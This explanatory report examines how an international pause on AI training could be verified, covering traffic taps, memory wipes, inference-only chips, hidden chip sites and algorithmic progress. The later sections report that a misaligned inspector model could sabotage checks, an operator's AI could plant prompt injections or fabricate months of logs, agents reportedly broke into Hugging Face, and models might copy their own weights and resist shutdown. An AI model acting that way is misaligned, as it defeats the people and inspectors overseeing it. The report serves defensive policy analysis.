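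A cheater might split a training run into a hundred million pieces, each as small as an ordinary request, but every piece would have to start from the partly trained model that the previous piece produced. For a model of V4-Pro's size, that partly trained model would take up 16 terabytes at ten bytes per parameter, a plausible figure for the weights and the running averages that training software keeps with them. A job that needs 16 terabytes of unapproved data to reproduce is easy to distinguish from one that needs 2 megabytes.

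Reinforcement learning is much harder to catch this way. A model that learns by practising tasks has to generate a huge number of attempts, and generating them is inference. If an operator used an approved model for this, every attempt would reproduce perfectly. The operator could then smuggle the text out as ordinary customer traffic and update the weights on hidden chips elsewhere. An approved model that designs experiments for a secret laboratory would also pass the check. Cankaya considers the use of approved models for forbidden purposes the hardest violation to detect. A person or a machine in the sealed room would have to read the text and judge what it was for.

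### Tests so far

Nobody has built the whole system, but several of its parts exist. Commercial taps already record traffic for stock exchanges, including a 60-device installation at Deutsche Börse in Frankfurt, but they don't have to withstand a hostile intelligence service. Cankaya has shown that software can reproduce the rounding of an AI chip exactly, though only for Qwen3 4B, a model about four hundred times smaller than V4-Pro. Hausenloy and Li built an automated inspector from Claude that used power, memory and temperature readings to tell training from inference. This was a demonstration, and the hard test would be whether the inspector works when an operator is trying to fool it.

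Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually make the sealed room unnecessary. With one, an operator could prove that a particular answer came from a particular model without showing the inspectors anything else. The obstacle is the computing required. Cankaya cites an experiment in which one Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens, which the chip could do in under a second without the proof. Operators could reduce the load by proving only a sample of answers. Three thousand such proofs would keep 28 chips busy for a day, which a large data centre could easily spare. Frontier models are far larger, though, and the proofs don't yet reproduce the way ordinary AI chips round numbers.

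Memory wiping has been tested on real equipment at least once. Inspectors fill a machine's memory with random noise, then ask for random pieces of it back within a strict time limit. A machine that still held a hidden, partly trained model would not have room for all the noise, and fetching the missing pieces from another machine would take too long. Afterwards the operator reloads only approved models. If inspectors do this often enough, no forbidden training run can get far.

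In a first test by the engineering firm Amodo Design, wiping a rack of servers took about a day and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched, enough to hold several partly trained models the size of V4-Pro. The solid-state drives seem to have been the main problem, and keeping them outside the monitored racks might cut the wiping time to about 43 minutes.

Even 43 minutes would probably be too slow. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a system would have to do at least one of three things to slow training substantially: account for more than 95 percent of the chips' computation, wipe their memory every few minutes, or re-run enough output to leave less than 0.01 percent of the traffic's capacity for hidden messages. The author knew of no demonstration that had achieved any of these.

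Chips can also leak information without using the monitored cable, for example through radio signals, sound or the power supply. Cankaya thinks engineers can hold such leaks below a few kilobits a second but should not expect to eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, a thief would need about 250 years to send out a terabyte of weights, but less than half a minute to send a one-page description of a better training method. The equipment could therefore protect a company's models quite well and still let its best ideas leak, so the company has a strong reason to resist it. Cankaya would guard the sealed room far more strictly than the rest of the building, because the inspectors' computers handle secrets there.

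### Auditors inside the companies

AI Frontiers argues that states don't need to wait for this technology. It proposes Whole-Lab Inspection, which would place American and Chinese inspectors inside the frontier companies, where they could go almost anywhere and would have read-only access to internal messages and work logs. Scher and Thiergart agree that greater access can often replace missing technology.

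Placing inspectors inside AI companies could begin as soon as governments agreed to it, and it would be cheap. If ten companies each had to admit 200 inspectors, and each inspector cost $400,000 a year, the total would be $800 million a year, about a week of OpenAI's revenue in the summer of 2026. Inspectors would also catch things that a network tap can't, such as a manager messaging staff to call a training run a customer project.

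These inspections would expose many of the developers' secrets. A Chinese inspector who read OpenAI's messages for a year would learn a great deal about how to train a frontier model cheaply. China could then resume development faster if the pause broke down, so the inspections would make breaking the pause more tempting. Military projects are another difficulty, because no intelligence agency will readily let a rival read its messages.

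Human auditors also work best at a company where humans do the research. People complain to colleagues, forget to delete messages and sometimes report their employers. If AI agents did most of the work, inspectors would face millions of pages of machine records and have few people to question. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, even though it was entitled to read their records. Auditors would therefore be most useful early, in the years before better tools were ready.

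### Switching chips off

If the chips have no power, inspectors don't have to work out what they are running. A rival's engineers could watch the operator disconnect the building, then seal the switchgear themselves and return at random times to check the seals. They would learn little beyond the number of chips in the building. But customers would lose their service, which is why Barnett treats this as a last resort. The chips would also still work, so a government that changed its mind could restart them quickly unless someone had removed them or was guarding the site.

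Governments could switch off only the chips that aren't needed to serve customers. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a related rule for a domestic pause. Until better measures are ready, companies would have to use all their compute to run inference for outside users. A regulator could then compare the number of tokens a company sold with the number its chips could have produced.

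Such a rule is weak because demand varies. Suppose customers keep 70,000 chips busy in the afternoon but only 30,000 at night. The company needs all 70,000, so the regulator can't disconnect any of them, yet 40,000 sit idle for hours. The company could use the idle chips for discounted overnight work for real customers, or it could train a model on them and invent customers to explain the activity. Someone would again have to look at the traffic to tell the difference.

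Future chips could also have a built-in off-switch. Each chip would contain many small circuits that required a fresh authorisation at regular intervals and blocked the chip's essential functions if none arrived. This would make a shutdown quicker to order and harder to reverse, but it would not work on chips already in use.

### Chips that cannot train

The hardwired pause of October 2026 would have factories make only chips that can run AI models but not train them. Holliday, who co-wrote the plan, told Nautilus that manufacturers could also set these chips to run only models that had passed a safety test.

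Someone could still use an inference-only chip to improve a model if the chip loads its weights from memory. Instead of the usual training step, a program can make small random changes to the weights, run the model and keep the changes that help. This requires only inference, but a great deal of it. Locking the chip to approved models would prevent this only as long as nobody broke the lock.

A stricter design builds one model permanently into the silicon. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday give such chips as an example of what factories could still make in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an op-ed also published in English in Mint. The Canadian company Taalas already has one. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, its HC1 contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with the weights etched into the circuits that do the arithmetic. Taalas claims it generates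 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, but nobody had published an independent test. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), by researchers in China, including some at the chipmaker Cambricon, describes a design based on the same idea.

No software can retrain weights that are part of a chip's wiring, but the operator cannot correct them either. If someone found a dangerous jailbreak, the operator would have to replace every chip. The HC1 holds 8 billion parameters, so a model as large as V4-Pro would need about 200 chips at the same density. *AI baked into silicon*, an enthusiastic newsletter post, claims that Taalas can produce a chip for a different model in about two months because it changes only two of the chip's roughly one hundred layers. Distributing the new chips would take longer. The HC1 has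 some memory for adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour. These would make repairs possible, but they would also let someone train the model a little.

Such chips make little commercial sense at present because a better model comes along every few months, but Eichengreen and his co-authors point out that a pause would remove this objection. Most of today's inference hardware is much less restricted. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* reports that manufacturers have begun to divide inference between two kinds of chip. One reads the prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and the other generates the answer, which depends mostly on fast memory. Nvidia and AMD use their general-purpose processors to read the prompt, and these can also train models. The giant Cerebras chip that AMD's partnership uses to generate the answer can train models too. A law would have to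 define "inference-only" by what a chip is physically unable to do, not by what its maker sells it for.

The plan relies on few firms being able to make advanced chips. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print them, and shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML gets its mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss. Krueger (2026), an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, also argues in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* that a pause has to target the chips. Barnett agrees that governments can monitor new production much more easily than chips already sold. He warns that this advantage would shrink if production spread to more firms, or if someone invented a way to make AI chips without today's enormous factories.

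For the first few years, however, nearly all chips would still be able to train models. Until factories had made enough replacements, the pause would depend on the taps, bandwidth limits and memory wipes described above, which Fithian concedes are still in development. He argues that cheating would require so much computation that it would be hard to pass off as inference. He estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips.

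That answer is good for the first years of a pause and gets weaker with time. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of $g$ each year, then after $t$ years a cheat could repeat Astra's training in the same number of months with

$N = \frac{100{,}000}{g^{t}}$

chips. With the threefold yearly saving that Scher and colleagues take as normal, it would need about 400 chips after five years and two after ten. If $g$ were only 1.3, it would still need more than 7,000 after ten years. The op-ed's claim that a pause could last "a decade or more" carries the condition that this depends on gains in training efficiency, and the condition matters more than the claim. A hardwired pause would slow those gains by making training chips scarce for researchers. The authors would also allow internationally governed "preserves", where scientists could use such chips for declared work, and some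 of that work might make training cheaper.

The op-ed raises two further problems. Someone would have to make a nearly complete census of existing chips, and the owners of the approved models could become privileged monopolists. The monopoly problem would be worse in a society that already relied on AI, because a ministry whose work ran on one company's hardwired model could not threaten to switch to a rival product for ten years.

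| Method | Readiness | Cost | What a rival's inspectors would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording traffic and re-running samples | Some parts tested; no complete system | Cankaya's target is below 10 percent of the monitored hardware | Hashes and short verdicts, plus anything that leaks |
| Auditors inside companies | As soon as governments agree | Mainly salaries | Messages, logs and probably training methods |
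| Switching chips off | Immediately | All the services those chips provided | The number and location of the chips |
| Inference-only chips | One small-model chip exists; replacing the old stock would take years | New chips for the whole industry | Factory output and chip designs |

### When the cheat has very capable AI

All of these methods were designed against human opponents. In an appendix, Scher and Thiergart ask how well they would hold up if AI systems matched human experts at most tasks. They start from a standard description of the most dangerous kind of attack on a data centre, in which up to about a thousand people spend years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. Very few states can mount such operations today, but expert-level AI could make them far more common, and the largest might use 100,000 AI workers.

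Cankaya's system has a partial defence, because an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to succeed every time. If there are three independent layers of checks and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of getting past each, it would get past all three 73 percent of the time, but its chance of doing so twenty times in a row is only about 0.2 percent. The inspectors can also keep the old hashes and examine them again with better software, so a cheat has to escape later checks too. But Cankaya concedes that an attacker could build a copy of the system and rehearse in private. Large numbers of AI hackers could rehearse millions of times and might find a single flaw that gets them past all three layers.

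AI would also help the defenders, though more with software than with hardware. They could update their software within days, but replacing a faulty tap or security chip in every data centre would take much longer. Scher and Thiergart warn that even trusted cryptography might fail. If a state learned to construct a harmless file with the same hash as a forbidden one, the whole record would become worthless.

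The simplest methods would probably remain the most reliable, because a chip can't compute without electricity, whatever an AI advises, and a hacker can't rewrite weights that are etched in silicon. Both methods still depend on people knowing where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart also imagine that superintelligent systems might invent a new way to make advanced chips, which would bypass the monitored factories. Auditors who read messages would probably be the easiest to deceive, because an AI system could write months of consistent e-mails and logs about work that never happened, though nobody has tested this against real inspectors.

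Scher and Thiergart think that if superintelligence already existed, inspectors would need entirely new methods, and that trying to design them now is probably futile. This affects how late a pause can come. The MIRI treaty would halt development before AI could automate AI research, so its inspectors would face opponents much like today's. Plan A would pause later, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, so its inspectors would face more capable opponents from the first day.

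Inspectors would also depend on AI, because only a model could read enough of the sampled text to judge what it was for. Scher and Thiergart warn that a misaligned model in that position might sabotage the checks. An aligned model could still fall for prompt injection, in which a text contains hidden instructions to the model that reads it, and the operator's own AI could write such instructions into its answers. Inspectors could limit the damage by leaving the model as little to decide as possible. For example, ordinary software can check whether a declared model is on the approved list, and hidden instructions in the text would not change the result.

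## Hidden chips and copied models

Inspectors can use network taps and sealed rooms to check only the chips they know about. A government that wanted to cheat could open its declared data centres to inspection and keep other chips elsewhere. Inspectors would therefore have to find any undeclared sites or satisfy themselves that there were none.

### Following the chips

New chips are the easier part to control. Koopmanschap and Barten note in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only three firms make that memory. Inspectors at these few sites could follow each chip through testing and packaging to a registered data centre, and governments could halt any factory that refused to let inspectors in.

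Some of the paperwork already exists. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post defending Plan A, describes rules that the Trump administration introduced in January 2026 as part of a policy of selling certain chips to China. The rules require chipmakers to verify their customers' identities, as banks do, and to certify how well those customers' own customers protect the chips from theft.

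Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the last 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. These figures show who owns the chips, but not where they are. Epoch's catalogue of data centres, which covers only the largest, accounted for 15 percent of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a fuller search could trace much of the rest and leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

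Future chips could help by proving where they are. A trusted server would send the chip a random number, the chip would sign it with a secret key, and the server would time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. This can show that a chip has left the country, but not which building it is in. Barnett proposes that new chips stop working unless they regularly prove their location, because owners could otherwise switch the check off.

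### Smuggled chips

Sales records are least useful for tracking smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China through 2025 in violation of US export controls. (An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.) The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000.

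The Chinese government may know where many of these chips are, and some of them probably sit in ordinary commercial data centres. If it joined a pause, it could order the owners to declare them, but American inspectors would have difficulty judging whether the declaration was complete. If China declared 700,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, that would closely match Epoch's median estimate, but the true total could still be 1.6 million, with 900,000 held back.

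Governments may also hide chips they bought legally. Barnett warns that a state expecting a ban might stockpile chips, and that states may refuse to let anyone count the chips in their military data centres. A government that was hiding nothing at such a site would have trouble proving it.

### Looking for the building

A large data centre is hard to disguise because it has to get rid of heat. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts, and cooling them takes an array of towers or large water chillers. The chips fit in a building of only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 3 percent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a building that small with an array of towers looks unusual from above.

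Koopmanschap and Barten find that this clue disappears quickly as a site shrinks. A site with a thousand H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and a hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. In a test they cite, a program that searches satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that their 10-megawatt limit rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

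Electricity records have a similar weakness. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, unlike most offices, but so do paper mills, smelters and cryptocurrency mines. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit, but a 100-kilowatt site is hard to pick out among millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

The table compares these clues with what each site could do with a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The training times are based on the same realistic H100 speed as before, assuming that the chips work together perfectly.

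| Chips at the site (H100s) | Power | What shows from outside | Time to repeat V4-Pro's main training run | Copies of V4-Pro it could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant and power supply | 3 days | 6,250 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water chillers | 4 weeks | 625 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital | 9 months | 62 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | Almost 8 years | 6 |

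A thousand chips, too few for satellites to spot reliably, could pass the MIRI treaty's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP in about a month. To enforce such a low limit, inspectors would have to rely mainly on tracing chips and on whistleblowers, and small sites have fewer employees who might come forward. All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

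### How much could stay hidden

Plan A is more optimistic. It estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. Most are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and the records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the others.

Of today's 20.2 million chips, 1.5 percent would be about 300,000, and Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of one million would be about 5 percent. Governments could narrow that gap with spies, subpoenas and access to company files, none of which Epoch had. But no government has attempted a census of chips, so the estimate depends on judgement about how well one would work.

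The plan's authors also tried to estimate how much computing power a covert Chinese project could gather. They assumed that China began diverting chips a year before the deal, that it did so competently, and that the United States carried out the plan competently too. Their 80 percent interval runs from 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute, obtained without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before they allow for the chance that someone discovers the project later. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the median is

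$\frac{1.5 \text{ million}}{200 \text{ million}} = 0.75 \text{ percent}$

of the total. The 1.5 percent that Astral Codex Ten treats as hidden is therefore close to the authors' bad case, not their central one.

Astral Codex Ten then says that the United States could be confident of auditing at least 98.5 percent of China's chips. That doesn't follow if the hidden 1.5 percent is a share of the world's chips and all of it belongs to China. Epoch's smuggling estimate implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, perhaps a tenth of the world total. At that share, 1.5 percent of the world's compute would be 15 percent of China's.

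The authors had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing, and they remain very uncertain. In the version of the scenario that includes a covert project, they gave the project about 500,000 H100-equivalents, a third of their median.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to calling the deal "trustless" because each side would still have to trust the other's initial declaration of its compute, as well as the inspectors and their equipment. The declaration matters because inspectors can't know they have traced 98.5 percent of the chips unless they know how many exist. If a factory had under-reported its output for a year, the search would look more complete than it was.

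### What a covert project could do

A project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents would be large by today's standards. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million at the end of 2025. The hidden chips could in principle repeat V4-Pro's main training run in four and a half hours. The project could also easily train a model as good as GPT-6 Astra, going by Fithian's estimate of what that model took to train.

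The project would also be hard to keep secret. At the H100's efficiency it would need 1.5 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, though newer chips would use less. Plan A describes a hypothetical site beneath a hydroelectric dam, where it could draw power without using the public grid. At $40,000 for each H100, the chips would cost $60 billion, or about $20 billion by 2029 if the price of computing keeps falling by 30 percent a year. A large state could afford that, but the payments might be traceable.

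In Plan A's scenario, a covert project could not keep up with the declared projects. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing AI research and development, nearly 70 times the computing power of the median covert project. Plan A calculates that a project on the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. It also favors getting most progress from adding chips rather than from new methods, which can leak to a covert project.

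That comparison is much less reassuring if the declared projects have stopped. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one of its authors said that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little under Plan A but might gain a lot during a long halt. He suggested that by 2040 it could have made its methods ten or a hundred times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research. This is a problem for MIRI's plan, which could keep development halted for decades.

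A critic in the same discussion thought a halt would be safer if governments also destroyed chip factories and much of the existing chip stock. A hidden AI would then find no huge data centres or robot factories to take over, and building its own would attract attention. He thought espionage had an over 70 percent chance of uncovering such a project, or about 11 percent a year over a decade. He also believed that most AI chips break after about five years. If that is right, a ten-year project would have to replace its whole stock at least once, from factories under inspection. The author replied that he didn't think the case for or against the general proposal was obvious.

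Starting early would help under either plan. If 1 percent of the world's chips stayed hidden, about 200,000 would be hidden today and 2 million in Plan A's scenario for 2029. Another Plan A author considers covert projects much more worrying if the deal begins after AI has automated coding. In the scenario, the deal begins about a year before that. A hidden laboratory staffed mostly by AI agents would also have far fewer people who might defect or talk.

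### Training spread over many small sites

A cheat could also avoid needing a large building by distributing training across many small sites that exchange compressed updates over ordinary networks. A thousand containers of 100 chips each would hold 100,000 chips, and satellites would be unlikely to spot any of the containers.

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful run of this kind so far reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, even with proper AI chips. A run on 100,000 H100s for five months would take about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, and 0.1 percent of that is about $5 \times 10^{23}$. That is a thousand times too small to threaten a pause set at the frontier, but already half of what the MIRI treaty would allow.

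The figure also reflects only what people have attempted. A state with its own fibre-optic cables and a strong reason to hide might get much further, and the methods are still improving. Barnett points out that frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing research on them. The title of one paper he cites (Charles et al., 2026) claims that training with little communication "scales reliably and robustly".

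Barnett discusses limiting the memory of clusters that inspectors don't monitor. At ten bytes per parameter, the 1.3 terabytes in the sixteen H100s that MIRI would leave unmonitored would be enough to train a model of about 130 billion parameters, less than a tenth the size of V4-Pro. Sites could divide a larger model among themselves, but they would have to exchange data far more often. Internet providers could look for the resulting traffic, although Barnett thinks a competent adversary might be able to disguise it.

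Spreading out also gives investigators more chances. If each of a thousand sites had a 1 percent chance of discovery, independent of the others, the chance that all of them escaped would be

$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$

or about 1 in 23,000. The real odds would be better for the cheat, because the sites would share the same disguise, and an inspector who found one container might take it for a small firm's undeclared computers.

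Phones and laptops are a more remote worry. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on them would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, more than anyone could use in secret. Plan A would reconsider this view if production of consumer devices were on track to roughly double.

### Once a dangerous model exists

Everything so far concerns hidden training. If someone has already trained a model that can automate AI research, a cheat needs only a copy and enough chips to run it. Inspectors who could reliably find 10,000 chips would have a good chance of catching someone training such a model on a single site, but almost no chance of spotting a container of chips running six copies of it.

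Finding the copies would be harder still, since a terabyte of weights fits on a portable drive. Barnett explains that a company also makes many copies during normal training, because it loads the weights onto different groups of chips and saves numerous checkpoints. A government could order the company to delete all of them, and the company might obey, but neither could prove to a rival state that no copies remained, because wiping a machine's memory shows only that this machine no longer holds the model.

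Even complete, tamper-proof records of the training wouldn't prove that no copy of the weights exists. Barnett notes that someone might recover the weights from a chip's physical emissions, and that this would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider because the developer owns the building. Someone might also have taken a copy before the surveillance began. He calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and wants states to prevent such models from being trained. If one were trained anyway, he would at least monitor everything its developer ran and watch for attempts to smuggle the weights out.

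Copies can also spread through theft. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in April that China's reasons to steal American AI were growing. The best models had begun to give an advantage in hacking, and Anthropic was keeping its Mythos model from the public, so China would have to steal the model to learn what it could do. AI companies also held lists of thousands of newly discovered software vulnerabilities. A pause would probably strengthen the motive, because a state that could no longer legally train a better model could still steal the best existing one. But a pause would also give that model's owner more time to improve security.

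A model might even spread by itself. Barnett considers future systems that could obtain computing power, copy their own weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. He cites a report by the research organisation RAND on extreme responses, such as shutting down the global internet or setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere to disable electronics. Even these might fail, since some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

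### Models that are already public

Anyone can copy a model whose weights are public without having to steal it. The most capable models are usually closed, but open models catch up soon after. DeepSeek estimated that V4 was 3 to 6 months behind, and in the summer of 2026 the blog post on chip regulation predicted that open models would match Claude Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months if trends held.

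This lag limits how long governments can take to act. Suppose a closed model that can automate AI research appears in January, and governments need until October to agree on a pause. With a lag of 6 to 12 months, by then anyone with a small cluster might be able to download an equally capable model.

Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030, but it would not try to track down existing ones. According to the blog post, the ban would probably sacrifice less than it seems to, because companies may stop giving models away once training them costs billions of dollars. In place of open weights, the plan would require companies to publish their research methods, so that others with enough chips could build comparable models. A commenter on the plan objected that people might use newly published techniques to make old open models dangerous. If that happened, a model that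 was harmless at release could become a threat years into a pause, and inspectors would have no count of its copies, which could be on thousands of drives.

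## AI research that continues without large training runs

New techniques can make old models more dangerous and new models cheaper to train. A pause that stopped only large training runs would therefore keep weakening as long as researchers could test ideas on a few chips.

### How better methods wear down a training threshold

A five-month run on 100,000 H100s uses about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, 500 times the MIRI treaty's limit. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a legal run could produce an equally capable model in a little under six years. Barnett therefore expects governments would have to keep lowering the limit. After two years, a limit as strict as the original $10^{24}$ would be about $10^{23}$ FLOP if methods improved threefold a year, but only $3 \times 10^{20}$ if they improved sixtyfold. Sixteen H100s can reach the lower of these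 limits in twelve hours, so enforcing it would require inspectors to supervise ordinary university laboratories.

A lower limit does nothing about chips that inspectors haven't found. Take a cheat with a hidden container of 100 H100s. In a year they can perform about $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. If a dangerous ability needs 1,000 times as much compute today, and better methods divide that requirement by $g$ each year, the gap closes after

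$t = \frac{\ln 1000}{\ln g}$

years. That is about 6.3 years if $g$ is 3, 3.9 years if it is 6, and 1.7 years if it is 60. All three are shorter than the ten-year pause that supporters of inference-only chips have in mind.

This assumes that research continues at its old pace, but a pause might slow it a great deal. Aaron Scher of MIRI, in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, a figure he calls speculative. If progress slowed to a tenth of the threefold rate, the gap would take 63 years to close. Researchers often duplicate each other's work, so losing nine-tenths of them would probably slow progress less than tenfold. At a third of its old pace, progress would close the gap in 19 years. Barnett thinks a pause longer than a few months would need at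 least some limits on research.

### Why the estimates differ

The best-known estimate, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, is that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. The study compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) recounts. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a common scale of ability and estimates how fast the compute needed for each level has fallen. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks only at the model that reached each level with the least compute and tracks how quickly that minimum fell.

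*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses experiments that train small models with old and new methods, and extrapolates the difference to larger models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the research on algorithmic progress and ends with its author's guess.

| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range given | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 3 times | 1.5 to 64 times, with updated data | Pretraining |
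| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 2 to 50 times | Mostly pretraining |
| MIRI | 16 times (median) or about 60 times (weighted average) | 2 to 200 times, around the author's own expectation of 20 | Pretraining and later training, 2023–2025 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 1.5 times at small scale, 2.5 times at large scale | Varies with scale | Pretraining |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 2 to 50 times | All training |

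The estimates vary partly because the lowest ones leave out post-training, the stages after pretraining that include the reinforcement learning behind recent gains in reasoning. Even the broader estimates capture post-training poorly because companies publish so little about it.

MIRI's estimate is also high because it measures how fast other developers match an ability that one developer has already reached. They can use distillation, training a small model on the output of a stronger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so the saving looks like the result of a better method even though the teacher had to be trained first.

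Existing frontier models would stay in use during a pause, so a developer violating it could secretly train a model on their answers. The high estimates are therefore the better guide to how soon a hidden cluster could match today's best models. Progress beyond that level would probably be closer to the lower estimates, because the developer would have no stronger model to learn from.

The data are also very noisy. MIRI's yearly rates ranged from 2-fold at one level of ability to 30,000-fold at another. A commenter on the full post took this as a sign that the method was unreliable, and blamed two unusually inefficient models for the result. When the author left both out, the weighted average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter still doubted the method, partly because developers increasingly tune their models for benchmarks. But he forecast that the compute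 needed for one level of ability would fall about 13-fold over the following year.

Other evidence supports the lower estimates. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the price of running openly available models to reach a fixed score on a hard science test fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Amodei's 2025 guess of a factor of about 4. A treaty based on the threefold figure would still have little margin for error. At Epoch AI's tenfold guess, the hidden container's 1,000-fold gap would close in three years.

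### Whether research needs large experiments

If researchers could find better methods only by running huge experiments, a ban on large training runs would stop most algorithmic progress too. There is some evidence that they do need such experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 percent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

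Both changes help large models more than small ones. Epoch AI reports that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6 in a run of $10^{15}$ FLOP and by a factor of 26 in a run thirty times larger. Extrapolating to $10^{23}$ FLOP gives a total reduction from both changes of more than 20,000-fold. Much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may therefore have come from applying a few old discoveries at ever larger scale, and a cap on compute would prevent that increase in scale.

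This would help much less against the hidden container. The "large scale" at which methods improved 2.5-fold a year is about $10^{23}$ FLOP, and 100 H100s can do more than ten times that in a year. If methods kept improving 2.5-fold a year, the 1,000-fold gap would close in about 7.5 years. The experiments went no higher than $10^{18}$ FLOP, so the result depends on extrapolating across five powers of ten. Epoch AI's author suspects that better training data explains much of the progress, and it isn't clear how much compute people need to find better data.

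Small experiments have produced useful ideas. In a 2025 study that Scher cites, Barnett examined the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of them. About half also took less than about $10^{21}$ FLOP in total, which eight H100s can do in four days. The MIRI treaty would leave that many chips unmonitored.

But an idea that works on eight chips may fail on 100,000. Researchers at Google and OpenAI have described promising ideas that failed in larger tests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while experiments used the other 90 percent. A company racing its competitors would presumably not use so much compute on experiments it didn't need.

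*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to test whether more research labour could make up for less compute. Extra labour could hardly replace compute in a model that assumed useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. If researchers can instead learn enough from small experiments, a shortage of compute would hold them back much less. A ban on large runs would therefore slow research by an unknown amount, and small experiments might be enough for a developer who secretly breaks the ban and is willing to progress slowly.

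### Checking what researchers do

Scher lists 28 ways to check whether people are obeying limits on research, and sorts them by what inspectors would be watching.

| What inspectors watch | Number of methods | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | A small project may leave few traces |
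| Declared laboratories and their staff | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, review of research plans and papers | Staff could do forbidden work elsewhere |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code and data, monitoring of inference | Hidden chips escape it |
| The spread of models and methods | 3 | Protecting weights and research secrets, not training models that can do AI research | A short description of an idea is easy to leak |

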